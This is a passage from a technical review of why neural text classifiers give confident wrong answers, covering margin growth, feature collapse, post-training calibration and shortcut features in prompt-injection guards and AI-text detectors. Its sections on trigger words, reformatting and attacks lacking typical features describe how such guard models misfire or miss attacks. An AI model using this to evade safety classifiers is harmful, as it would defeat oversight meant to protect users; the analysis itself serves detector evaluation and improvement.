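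Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 110-layer image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its log loss got worse. They also found that ECE rose with the network's depth and width and fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving even when the penalty was too strong for the best accuracy. They do not claim that size and weak penalties cause miscalibration, but both results fit the explanation that margins grow during training, because a larger network can fit more of its training labels and weight decay gives the loss a minimum at finite weights.

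The theorem describes the limit of very long training with fixed features and no weight decay. Developers usually fine-tune encoders for only a few epochs, often with Adam, which can lead to a different ŵ. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so margins may not grow logarithmically. But a classifier can become overconfident long before it reaches the limit, since a margin of 7 already gives a confidence of 0.999.

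### The score measures one direction

Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the feature vector *h*, plus a constant offset. If w_a and w_b are the weight vectors of two classes, and b_a and b_b are their offsets, then

margin = (w_a − w_b) · h + (b_a − b_b)

Any part of *h* at right angles to w_a − w_b adds nothing to the margin.

Suppose that feature vectors have only two entries, that w_a − w_b is (2, 0), and that the offsets are equal. The training texts of class *a* lie around (4, 0) and those of class *b* around (−4, 0). Four new texts get these scores:

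| Feature vector | Margin | Confidence | Distance from the nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| (4, 9) | 8 | 0.9997 | 9 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 3 |
| (0, 9) | 0 | 0.50 | 9.8 |

The text at (4, 9) is far from all the training data, but it gets the same confidence as a typical member of class *a*. The text at (1, 0) is much closer to the training data and gets a lower confidence because it is nearer the boundary. Being unlike the training data lowers a text's confidence only if it also puts the text nearer the boundary.

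In a two-class BERT with a 768-entry feature vector, only one direction affects the margin, and the other 767 independent directions have no effect on it. With eleven classes, at most ten independent directions affect the probabilities. Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so it cannot recover the information in the other directions.

Training can increase the margin by turning w_a − w_b towards a better direction or by making it longer. If w_a − w_b were (1, 0) in the example, the text at (4, 9) would have a confidence of 0.982, and doubling the vector's length would raise this to 0.9997 without adding any information about the text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors of AI-written text mostly amplify a direction that exists before fine-tuning. A linear classifier on the features of an encoder without fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 0.752 on text from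 unseen AI models, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector. About three quarters of the detector's advantage over guessing was therefore available before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned detector nevertheless gave formal essays by human native speakers a median AI score of 0.995.

### Certainty far from the data

In one large family of networks, those built from weighted sums and ReLUs (units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero), confidence almost always approaches 1 as the input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Each of these networks divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

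The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Then for almost every input *x*, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as the multiplier α grows. The proof takes four steps:

1. Follow the straight line from the origin through *x*. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them.
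2. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate as α increases.
3. The classes have different weights, so for almost every *x* one class's logit rises faster than all the others.
4. Its lead over each other class grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability of 1.

Temperature scaling only delays the margin's growth. If the margin in the last region is 0.5α − 3, it reaches 7 at α = 20. With a temperature of 10, the scaled margin reaches 7 at α = 146 and keeps rising after that.

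Hein and colleagues multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until image classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across four classifiers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the valid maximum of 1. But when the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

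Ordinary unfamiliar images had much less extreme scores. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. The theorem concerns inputs far away in the input space, and real unfamiliar images are not necessarily that far away.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to text

A text classifier replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table and reads a limited number of tokens at a time. The number of possible inputs is therefore enormous but finite, and the inputs cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Transformers also contain operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs. Attention, for example, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the input space does not divide into regions where the network applies constant weights.

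Layer normalization, which BERT and its successors use, would rule out the theorem's conclusion even if the inputs were unbounded. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned multiplier and offset to each entry. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits that follow it remain bounded, so confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalization, which uses averages from the training data instead, gives no such guarantee.

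This bound is too loose to prevent high-confidence errors. Before the learned multipliers and offsets, a normalized vector with 768 entries has a length of √768, or about 27.7. If it went straight into the head, a weight difference of length 0.25, which is about 0.009 per entry if spread evenly, could produce a margin of about 7. Text classifiers can therefore reach 0.999 easily, and do so on ordinary sentences such as the first section's "I hate this so much!"

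The projection argument still applies to text because it requires only a linear head. However, it does not establish where an encoder places unfamiliar text. For example, if the encoder placed a security manual near the decision boundary, a prompt-injection detector would classify it with low confidence.

### Feature collapse

In the two-dimensional example, a program that checked the whole feature vector could easily detect that (4, 9) is unusual. It could not do so if the encoder had placed the unfamiliar text at (4, 0), a problem researchers call feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that when an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, it is also the same distance from each class centre, so measuring distances in feature space cannot expose it.

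Training encourages the encoder to discard differences that do not help separate the classes. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this. Suppose all training data come from one domain, such as X-rays, and the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class. A representation that keeps everything needed for the labels and as little else as possible then contains no domain information. Yang, Kar and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but they acknowledge that real networks may compress only partially, and ordinary cross-entropy does not explicitly penalize extra information.

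Experiments with images partly support this claim. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a pre-trained network fine-tuned on a single domain also accepted 38.9% of images from other domains. A method that compared images using features from a pre-trained model without fine-tuning accepted only 0.9%.

A related pattern, called neural collapse, appears late in training. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their average, and the head's weights line up with those averages. With two classes, the training texts end up in two tight clusters on one line. *CÆNL* (2026) reports a proof that the best solutions for certain transformers with layer normalization and penalties on their weights are close to this arrangement, and get closer as depth increases.

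Neural collapse describes the features of the training data and does not determine where the features of unfamiliar text will lie. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a finding that unfamiliar inputs are harder to separate from familiar ones when features are close to neural collapse, but it also cites a method that uses the regular arrangement of those features to detect unfamiliar inputs.

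In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in text. They tried to tell familiar from unfamiliar text by its distance from the nearest class centre, using RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning. The table gives average AUROC. "New source" means the same task on text from another collection, such as long film reviews instead of single review sentences.

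| Warning sign | New source | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Distance in fine-tuned features | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Distance in pre-trained features | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning made text from a new source much harder to recognize but new classes easier to recognize, so the collapse is selective. It is also partial, because an AUROC of 0.72 means that some information about the source remained after fine-tuning.

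The long film reviews averaged 230 tokens and the familiar sentences 19, so length alone would have separated them. During fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could use the model's features to recover a text's length and detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both abilities declined as the fine-tuned model's accuracy on film reviews rose, and the model also became worse at recognizing the long reviews as unfamiliar. Three methods that preserve more of the original features each reduced the damage somewhat, which suggests that losing those features helped cause it.

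Ignoring a text's source helps a film-review classifier label book reviews correctly, but it also causes high-confidence errors when unfamiliar text resembles a class it does not belong to.

### Confident answers to fragments

Classifiers can also stay confident when most of a text is missing. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's confidence and stopped before its answer changed. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened only the second sentence, to an average of 1.5 words.

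In one pair, the first sentence described a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the second was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model classified the pair as a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the second sentence was cut to "dancing", the model still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706. Across the task, removing words lowered confidence only slightly. In a reading comprehension test, the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did".

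Feng and colleagues then asked people to classify examples that the models had got right, using the same fragments. Human accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, but only from 76% to 61% on contradictions and from 55% to 53% on pairs with neither relation. The claim that the fragments carry no information is therefore best supported for the first group.

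The method searches for fragments that preserve the answer, so its results are weak evidence of how often a classifier would be confident on naturally short text. The models also predate BERT. But the result fits the projection argument, since deleting words that barely affect the margin leaves the confidence nearly unchanged, however odd the remaining text is. The training data contained no fragments labeled "impossible to say", so training had not lowered the models' confidence on them.

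### Post-training of language models

Developers usually post-train general language models before they are used as classifiers. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. Post-training also often makes the model's label probabilities more extreme.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base and post-trained models from five companies on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's models did not. Among models trained to reason before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it more spread out. The developers' training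 methods probably explain these differences, but Müller and colleagues could not test this without access to the details of those methods.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each written answer, so the values are not classification scores. The table is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

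| Model | Share of answers at 0.95 or more, base → post-trained | Accuracy of those answers, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% → 25% | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% → 31% | 97% → 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% → 25% | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% → 24% | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% → 39% | 96% → 77% |

High confidence was trustworthy in all five base models but in none of the post-trained ones. The post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models. Their overall accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower, but that drop is far too small to explain the increase. The chat format explains part of the increase, but in a separate comparison of three models, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models when the format was removed.

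Huang and colleagues also traced the margin between the two most likely tokens through the layers of Mistral-7B. For both right and wrong answers, it stayed near zero for most of the network and rose above 4 in the last few layers. They had selected only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, which guaranteed a large final margin. The informative result is that the margin in earlier layers did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

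Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of post-training, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Its loss has the same shape as cross-entropy, and the slope never reaches zero however strongly the model favours the preferred answer. When Huang and colleagues continued DPO on Mistral-7B for ten epochs, the average margin rose from 3.61 in the first epoch to 4.51 in the last. High-confidence errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 after eight epochs, then fell to 2,137. But Qwen3-8B's margin hardly grew under DPO, so a loss whose slope never reaches zero does not always produce rapid growth.

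Xie and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on correct labels should have the opposite effect, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. As described earlier, this fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. They also trained two more copies on the same data, and ECE fell only to 0.117 with DPO and to 0.135 with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Neither method made ECE worse here, although the researchers blame both for overconfidence. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning on labels repaired its calibration and that the other two methods mostly did not.

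Fine-tuning on labels also spread out the scores. When the original model judged whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct, only about 6% of its scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9. After fine-tuning, about 82% did.

This does not contradict the theorem on growing weights. Matching the true probabilities minimizes log loss over all the text a model might receive, but a model that can fit every label in its training set lowers the training loss further by moving towards certainty. Xie and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps and tested on similar questions, and training probably ended well before that point. Fine-tuning on examples does not always help. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence in pairs of written outputs before and after such training. In 10 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the more common fault was that confidence rose in the worse output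 or fell in the better one, although the quality of neither had changed.

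## Whether the errors come from features that separate the classes

A classifier learns to use any property of a text that separated the classes in its training data, even if it is unrelated to what the classes mean. If nearly all the training texts that mention hidden instructions are attacks, a detector may treat such a mention as strong evidence of an attack and flag a harmless security manual with near-certainty.

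### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a classifier gives an unfamiliar text a high-confidence wrong answer because the text has class-discriminative features of the wrong class. These are properties of the text, as the model represents it, that separated the classes in training, whether or not they define the classes. The hypothesis is causal, so removing such a feature without changing the text's true class should shrink the wrong answer's margin, and adding it to other texts with the same true class should push them towards the same mistake.

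Two such features could be enough to produce a near-certain score. Suppose half the training texts are attacks, and a certain word appears in 20% of the attacks but only 0.2% of the harmless texts. The word multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, which adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the margin. Two such words, if they occur independently within each class, add 9.2 and give a confidence of 0.9999. That confidence is right for text like the training data. But if security manuals use both words as often as attacks do, the words don't help distinguish a manual from an attack, and the classifier still adds 9.2 to the margin.

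Several other explanations could account for the same errors, and each makes its own prediction.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Badly scaled score | Wrong answers have smaller margins than right ones, so correcting the scale removes their high confidence |
| Misplaced threshold | Some threshold removes most false alarms and still catches most attacks |
| Ambiguous labels | Careful annotators disagree about the texts, or agree with the classifier |
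| Missing training coverage | Errors become more common as texts get less like the training data, whatever features they have |
| Class-discriminative features | Among equally unfamiliar texts, errors are concentrated in those with the feature, and changing the feature changes the margin |

For PIDS-Bench, the label audit suggests that ambiguous labels explain few of the errors, and a better threshold removes only a quarter to a half of the false alarms on public texts. Missing coverage is harder to distinguish from the hypothesis, since a word often separates the classes in training only because the training data lacks harmless texts containing it. But missing coverage alone does not explain why the classifier gives one wrong answer rather than another, or why it is so confident.

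### Shortcuts and trigger words

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it separates the classes in training but does not define them. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a well-known test for shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another. In many of its pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT and other models trained on MNLI usually predicted that the second sentence followed.

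In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) connected features of this kind to confident errors that remain after temperature scaling. They picked out images whose predicted label flipped after an unusually small change, given the image classifier's confidence. The classifiers mislabeled more of these images than their confidence implied. Bennette and colleagues suspected that the predictions relied on fragile features, but any source of grouping loss could produce this pattern, so the result does not show that features were the cause.

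Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set for prompt-injection detectors called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless text, looked for those that ranked much higher in attacks, and kept 113 after checks by a language model and three human raters. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the words. The table shows the share of these texts that each detector flagged and the share of ordinary harmless text that it flagged.

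| Detector | Ordinary harmless text flagged | NotInject flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 65% | 94% |
| Deepset | 66% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (first version) | 73% | 99% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14% | 43% |
| LakeraGuard | 9% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 0.3% |

The first three detectors flag most harmless text anyway, so trigger words explain only part of their poor results on NotInject. ProtectAI-v2 is a better example of the effect of trigger words, because its false-alarm rate tripled. But the two sets of texts also differ in topic and origin, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

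Comparing texts within NotInject avoids much of this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them all in the same way. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that three guard models, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, flagged more of the texts as the number of trigger words increased.

Li and Liu also found that when ProtectAI-v2 wrongly flagged a question about ignoring a warning in some code, it had given the word "ignore" a very high attention weight. Attention weights show which positions a network draws on, but not whether the answer would change without them. Retraining gave more direct evidence. Li and Liu fed every token in the vocabulary to their own detector, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then added 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Its accuracy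 on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

The hypothesis predicts this when training breaks the link between a word and a class. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training texts and the NotInject texts from the same instructions, so the detector could also have learned to recognize their shared style. When Shire and Kim tried a similar remedy, it worked on texts like those added to the training data but barely helped on harmless text from public collections.

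### Vocabulary and form in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim's logistic regression gives every word and word pair a weight, which shows what drives its scores. Terms with large weights for the attack class include "tool" (5.9), "internal" (5.8), "system" (5.1), "guidelines" (5.0), "instructions" (4.5) and "hidden" (4.1). Such terms are common in harmless text too. Of the 872 hard-benign texts from public collections, 39% contain terms about systems, tools or context, and 23% contain terms associated with overriding instructions. A request for help making a legal research tool resistant to hijacking got an attack score of 0.85.

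This doesn't tell us much about the hypothesis, because a linear model's score is always a sum of weighted terms, so its false alarms can only come from those terms. Shire and Kim also leave the largest weights out of their list, which belong to common words such as "and", "the" and "you". Those weights may reflect differences in style between the attacks and the harmless training texts, and they could also cause false alarms.

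A simple keyword matcher, which learns nothing from data, flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign set. Shire and Kim take this as a sign that security vocabulary is a source of over-flagging. But the matcher caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set, so its patterns are much more common in the hard-benign texts than in those attacks. If the patterns are just as rare in the training attacks, learning them would have helped a neural detector very little. It would help to know whether the matcher and the neural detectors flagged the same texts.

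The neural detectors also flagged texts with an instruction-like form more often than other texts. Shire and Kim tagged public texts that explicitly had this form, such as those asking the model to play a role or run a command. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the tagged texts and 24.7% of the others, and DistilBERT flagged 69.9% and 41.3%. Within a single collection, DeBERTa still flagged 62.7% of the tagged texts and 38.3% of the others, so the difference does not come only from comparing different sources.

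Instruction-like form explains only some of the false alarms. The rates imply that about a fifth of the texts had the tag, so nearly two thirds of DeBERTa's false alarms were on texts without it. The false-alarm rate on these untagged texts was still twenty times the rate on familiar harmless text. A text's source also mattered after accounting for form, with a partial correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for form. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the texts from LMSYS, a collection absent from the training data, but 18% and 5% of those from two collections that the training data included in reworded versions. Gaps in the training data's coverage would produce this pattern, but three collections are too few to establish that they caused it.

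In another test, Shire and Kim changed the format of 333 hard-benign texts in three ways meant to preserve their meaning. DeBERTa flagged between 72% and 92% of the reformatted texts, depending on the format, compared with 38% of the whole hard-benign set. Reformatting the same requests gives better causal evidence than comparing different texts. But the new formats also made the texts less familiar, and the test had no control format that was equally unusual but unrelated to attacks. Nobody independently checked that the reformatted texts kept their meaning.

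Shire and Kim did not examine the internal representations of DistilBERT or DeBERTa, so learned features remain a hypothesis for these detectors.

### Harmful wording and short fragments

The same hypothesis can explain missed attacks, since an attack without the usual features of attacks should get a low score. A prompt injection, for example, need not contain harmful language. Biswas independently varied whether an instruction was worded harmfully and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard responded more to harmful wording than to placement, and Biswas concludes that the detectors rely on content rather than structure.

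That conclusion fits the larger Prompt Guard, although its average scores were low in all four conditions. It does not fit ProtectAI-v2, whose scores depended strongly on context. When instructions stood alone, ProtectAI-v2 scored the harmful ones lower than the harmless-sounding ones. The two detectors therefore seem to have learned different features.

Lek and colleagues tested how much of a prompt a guard model needs before it becomes certain. They revealed XSTest prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and recorded the score at each step. Several guard models jumped from a low score to near-certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. The jump is reasonable if the phrase settles the question, but it is a sign of a shortcut if the score stays high after the rest of the prompt shows that the request is harmless. They report high confidence even where the phrase was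 misleading, but their detailed examples are three versions of one request.

### Typicality in detectors of AI-written text

Smirnov tests one feature, typicality (how predictable a text is to a language model), in much more detail. AI-written text is usually predictable, but so is polished formal prose, which could explain why the fine-tuned detector gave formal human essays a median AI score of 0.995. The same detector gave a median score of about 0.1 to AI text generated with a lot of randomness.

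To find the feature, Smirnov took an encoder before any fine-tuning, averaged its feature vectors for AI texts and for human texts, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in feature space. A second direction, based on how predictable different human texts are, was similar, with a cosine of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. Smirnov calls this the typicality axis.

Smirnov then split the fine-tuned detector into the part that follows this axis, inherited from the original encoder, and the part that fine-tuning added. On text from AI models absent from training, the inherited part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, and the added part only 0.55 to 0.60. The inherited part also produced the false alarms on formal essays. When Smirnov compared AI and human texts with the same typicality on the encoder's own axis, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for unseen AI models but stayed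 at 0.99 on familiar news data. Fine-tuning had therefore added other useful features, but they mostly failed on new AI models.

Smirnov then changed typicality directly.

- Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the rise for fluent native writing. Similar edits to news text that was already clean had almost no effect.
- Raising a text generator's sampling temperature makes its word choices less predictable. With a higher temperature, 86 of 100 AI texts that the detector had caught were classified as human.
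- When both typicality and formality varied, typicality had 2.6 to 8.6 times as much effect on the score, depending on the detector.

These edits are better evidence than correlations, and the clean-text control shows that editing alone does not raise the score. But correcting grammar also removes mistakes, which may themselves indicate a human writer. Detectors also flag heavily corrupted text as AI-written even though it is very unpredictable, so the relationship does not hold at the extremes. Typicality is therefore an important feature, but not the only one.

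Gaps in the training data explain these false alarms less well. The detector flagged 4.9% of new human texts from its main training collection, close to the 4.5% it flagged of those it had trained on. It flagged 72% of scripted dialogue, which was unfamiliar but very predictable. The main result also held for a Chinese detector, which flagged 14.5% of formal human articles and 1.8% of informal human text.

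### Why typicality is not simply spurious

Discarding a spurious feature should normally make a classifier more reliable on new data. Typicality, however, helps the detector identify text from AI models it has never seen, although it fails on one group of human writers. Discarding typicality could protect those writers but make the detector miss more AI text.

The ideal evidence of AI authorship is a ratio:

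probability of the text if an AI wrote it / probability of the text if a human wrote it

Suppose a polished sentence is 20 times as probable as a casual one, both in AI text and in formal human writing. For a formal writer, the ratio of AI probability to human probability is then the same for both sentences, so the polish is not evidence that AI wrote the text. A score that uses only the log of the AI probability is still higher for the polished sentence by ln 20, or about 3. Smirnov argues that scores based on predictability alone make this mistake, and found that gradually adding the human probability back into the score removed the extra false alarms on formal writing.

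Binoculars, a detector that compares a text's predictability under two language models, was no more likely to give high scores to formal writers than to informal ones. But it detected only 16% of the text from unseen AI models, while a classifier using an encoder's features detected 97% at the same false-alarm rate.

The severity of the problem depends on the threshold. The human essays score very high, but most text from familiar AI models scores even higher, so Smirnov could set a threshold that caught 90% of that text and flagged only 5.5% of the formal essays. For familiar AI models, much of the problem is therefore the scale of the score. Rescaling cannot fix the errors on unseen AI models, where the same kind of detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections to catch 90% of the AI text.

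### Attempts to remove the feature

Smirnov tried six families of interventions. The table shows the main results for formal human writing, mostly at a threshold that catches 90% of text from familiar AI models.

| Intervention | Human text flagged | Detection of text from unseen AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the typicality axis in a trained detector | 5.5% → 4.7% of essays | almost unchanged |
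| LEACE, which erases a property from the features so that no linear classifier can recover it | up 10.7 points on essays | almost unchanged |
| Training for features that work the same way across AI models | 4.6% → 4.0% of essays | almost unchanged |
| Penalizing any correlation between score and typicality | 40% → 98% of essays (RoBERTa) | AUROC from about 0.9 to between 0.04 and 0.21 |
| Adversarial training to hide typicality | 21% → 32% of news articles | AUROC from 0.76 to 0.16 |
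| Removing the axis during training | 0.2% → 2.5% of news articles | almost unchanged |

None of them solved the problem. With RoBERTa, the third reduced the share of text from unseen AI models caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from 87% to 10%, although it appears harmless with ELECTRA, the encoder shown in the table. Removing the axis during training failed partly because the network had kept the information, which a new classifier could recover.

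Some of these failures are less informative than they look. An AUROC of 0.04 means that AI text nearly always scored below human text. The detector still separated the two classes, and reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.96. The penalty seems to have reversed the ranking. Several tests also started with only about 5% of essays flagged, so there was little over-flagging to remove.

Smirnov also compared released detectors and found that those that worked better on unseen AI models tended to be less fair to formal writers, with a rank correlation of −0.85. But the comparison left out 20 detectors that were poor on both measures. Excluding them makes a negative correlation more likely even if the two measures are unrelated.

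### How far the impossibility result reaches

Smirnov presents these failures as examples of a general impossibility. The proofs assume that a detector's score for human text depends only on *s*, the text's position on the typicality axis, and never falls as *s* rises. Order-preserving recalibration can then only move a cutoff on *s*. The share of AI text to be caught determines that cutoff, which determines the false-alarm rate for every group of writers, so recalibration cannot lower the rate for formal writers without catching less AI text.

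A second result covers every rule that uses only *s*:

share of AI text caught − share of formal human text flagged ≤ D

D is the total variation distance between the two groups' values of *s*, which is the largest possible difference between how often one group's values fall in a given set and how often the other group's do. If D is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of AI text must flag at least 60% of formal human text.

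Both results follow from the assumption, but neither applies to detectors that use other features. Smirnov acknowledges there is no proof that removing dependence on typicality must make detectors worse on unseen AI models, whatever the training method. The evidence for this broader claim comes from the methods tried, and some of the paper's results limit it.

The assumption is weakest on out-of-distribution text, where the claim matters most. One direction was enough to reproduce the detector's performance on familiar text, but out-of-distribution text required between 3 and 10. The paper is also inconsistent about how closely the typicality axis aligns with the detector's decision. One appendix reports a cosine of 0.79 with the direction that determines the score, but another reports only 0.10 with a linear approximation of the decision. If the second figure is right, the two directions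 are nearly perpendicular, so subtracting the axis would change few decisions whether or not typicality mattered. Typicality could still be correlated with the score, because texts can vary along both directions together.

Using a different detector or different data can also reduce false alarms. A fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters flagged 61% of news articles at its default threshold. Moving the threshold reduced this to 16%, and the model still caught 90% of the AI text. For simple classifiers on encoder features without fine-tuning, adding a few dozen labelled human texts in a formal style removed the bias without making the classifiers worse at detecting unseen AI models. But labels for one group of writers could increase false alarms for another, so a developer would need examples from every group.

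Typicality may not remain a reliable sign of AI text either. On output from 2025 commercial models, the axis from encoders without fine-tuning could not separate AI text from newspaper articles (AUROC between 0.25 and 0.50). In fine-tuned encoders, no method that Smirnov tried without labelled formal writing both removed the over-flagging and kept the ability to detect new AI models, though this does not show that such a method is impossible.

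### Experiments that would settle the question

Matched pairs of texts would test the hypothesis for neural classifiers most directly. Writers could produce two harmless versions of a security manual that differ only in the suspected feature, and a third version with an equally unusual change unrelated to attacks. If the feature causes the errors, it should raise the margin much more than the unrelated change does. Researchers should record margins as well as confidence, because when the margin falls from 9 to 7, confidence falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9991. They also need pairs that share the feature but belong to different classes, to see whether the detector can use anything else to tell the classes apart.

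Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, used matched pairs to study detectors of AI-written text in Russian. In each pair, the same AI model wrote both texts for the same task, and only the wording of the brief differed. Three of four scoring methods rated the texts from one brief as less machine-like, while the fourth rated them as more machine-like. One of the methods, a classifier using 22 style features, gave these texts an average AI probability 0.09 lower, but the difference disappeared when Kirichenko retrained the classifier without the formatting features. In one document, changing only the formatting marks lowered the AI probability from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier tested.

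The same study shows that a good ranking does not rule out shortcuts. A classifier given only the source of each text had a median AUROC of 1.0, but at a threshold of 0.5 it typically flagged every human text from a new source.

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a score, so they could find candidate features without anyone guessing them in advance. The estimates need checking, which researchers could do by replacing the highest-ranked words in a wrongly flagged manual with natural alternatives and comparing the result with replacing random words of similar frequency. Deleting words is a poorer test because it creates odd fragments like those in the experiments by Feng and colleagues.

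Researchers could also remove a feature from a detector's internal representation and test the detector again. They should identify the feature from training data alone, confirm that a new classifier cannot recover it, and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction. The retest should cover harmless texts and unseen attacks, with the threshold set to catch the same share of attacks as before. If false alarms fall and detection does not, the feature was causing avoidable errors. If both fall, the detector was relying on the feature for its correct answers too.

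Testing the hypothesis separately from missing coverage requires control over training. A developer could train several copies of a detector on the same harmless texts and change only how often the suspected words appear in the attacks. If the copies trained with more of these words in the attacks gave new security manuals larger attack margins, the difference would have to come from what the detector had learned about the words, since every copy would have the same coverage of harmless text.

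## Remedies in training

Retraining a classifier can change how it represents each text, which no post-hoc method can do. Retraining may lower ECE, improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, or reduce the number of wrong answers. A method can do one of these without the others, and many papers measure only ECE.

### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target for the labelled class is a probability of 1. No finite margin reaches that target, so margins keep growing. Label smoothing sets a lower target. In the version that Desai and Durrett used, the labelled class has a target of 1 − α and the other K − 1 classes share α equally. The loss on one text is then

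−(1 − α) × ln p(labelled class) − α/(K − 1) × sum of ln p(each other class)

With two classes and α = 0.1, the slope of this loss with respect to the margin is the probability of the labelled class minus 0.9. The slope is zero at a margin of 2.2, and training pushes larger margins back down. Both errors and correct answers on new text should then have smaller margins.

Desai and Durrett trained BERT and RoBERTa with label smoothing (α = 0.1) on the three tasks they had used to test temperature scaling. The table compares ordinary and smoothed training, both without temperature scaling.

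| Model | Trained on → tested on | ECE on the training dataset's test set, ordinary → smoothed | ECE on the new dataset, ordinary → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI → MNLI | 0.025 → 0.071 | 0.070 → 0.037 |
| BERT | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 0.027 → 0.063 | 0.085 → 0.063 |
| BERT | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.025 → 0.100 | 0.126 → 0.057 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | 0.019 → 0.064 | 0.036 → 0.045 |
| RoBERTa | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 0.023 → 0.061 | 0.096 → 0.089 |
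| RoBERTa | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.018 → 0.088 | 0.119 → 0.021 |

Label smoothing raised ECE in all six tests on familiar text and lowered it in five of the six on new datasets. The biggest improvement was on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa with ordinary training is right only 42% of the time, so almost any reduction in confidence would help. On familiar text, both models were already close to calibrated, and smoothing probably made them underconfident. A temperature below 1 should correct that, but temperature scaling raised the smoothed models' ECE further in all six tests on familiar text. Desai and Durrett may have fitted the temperatures to smoothed labels, which could explain the increase.

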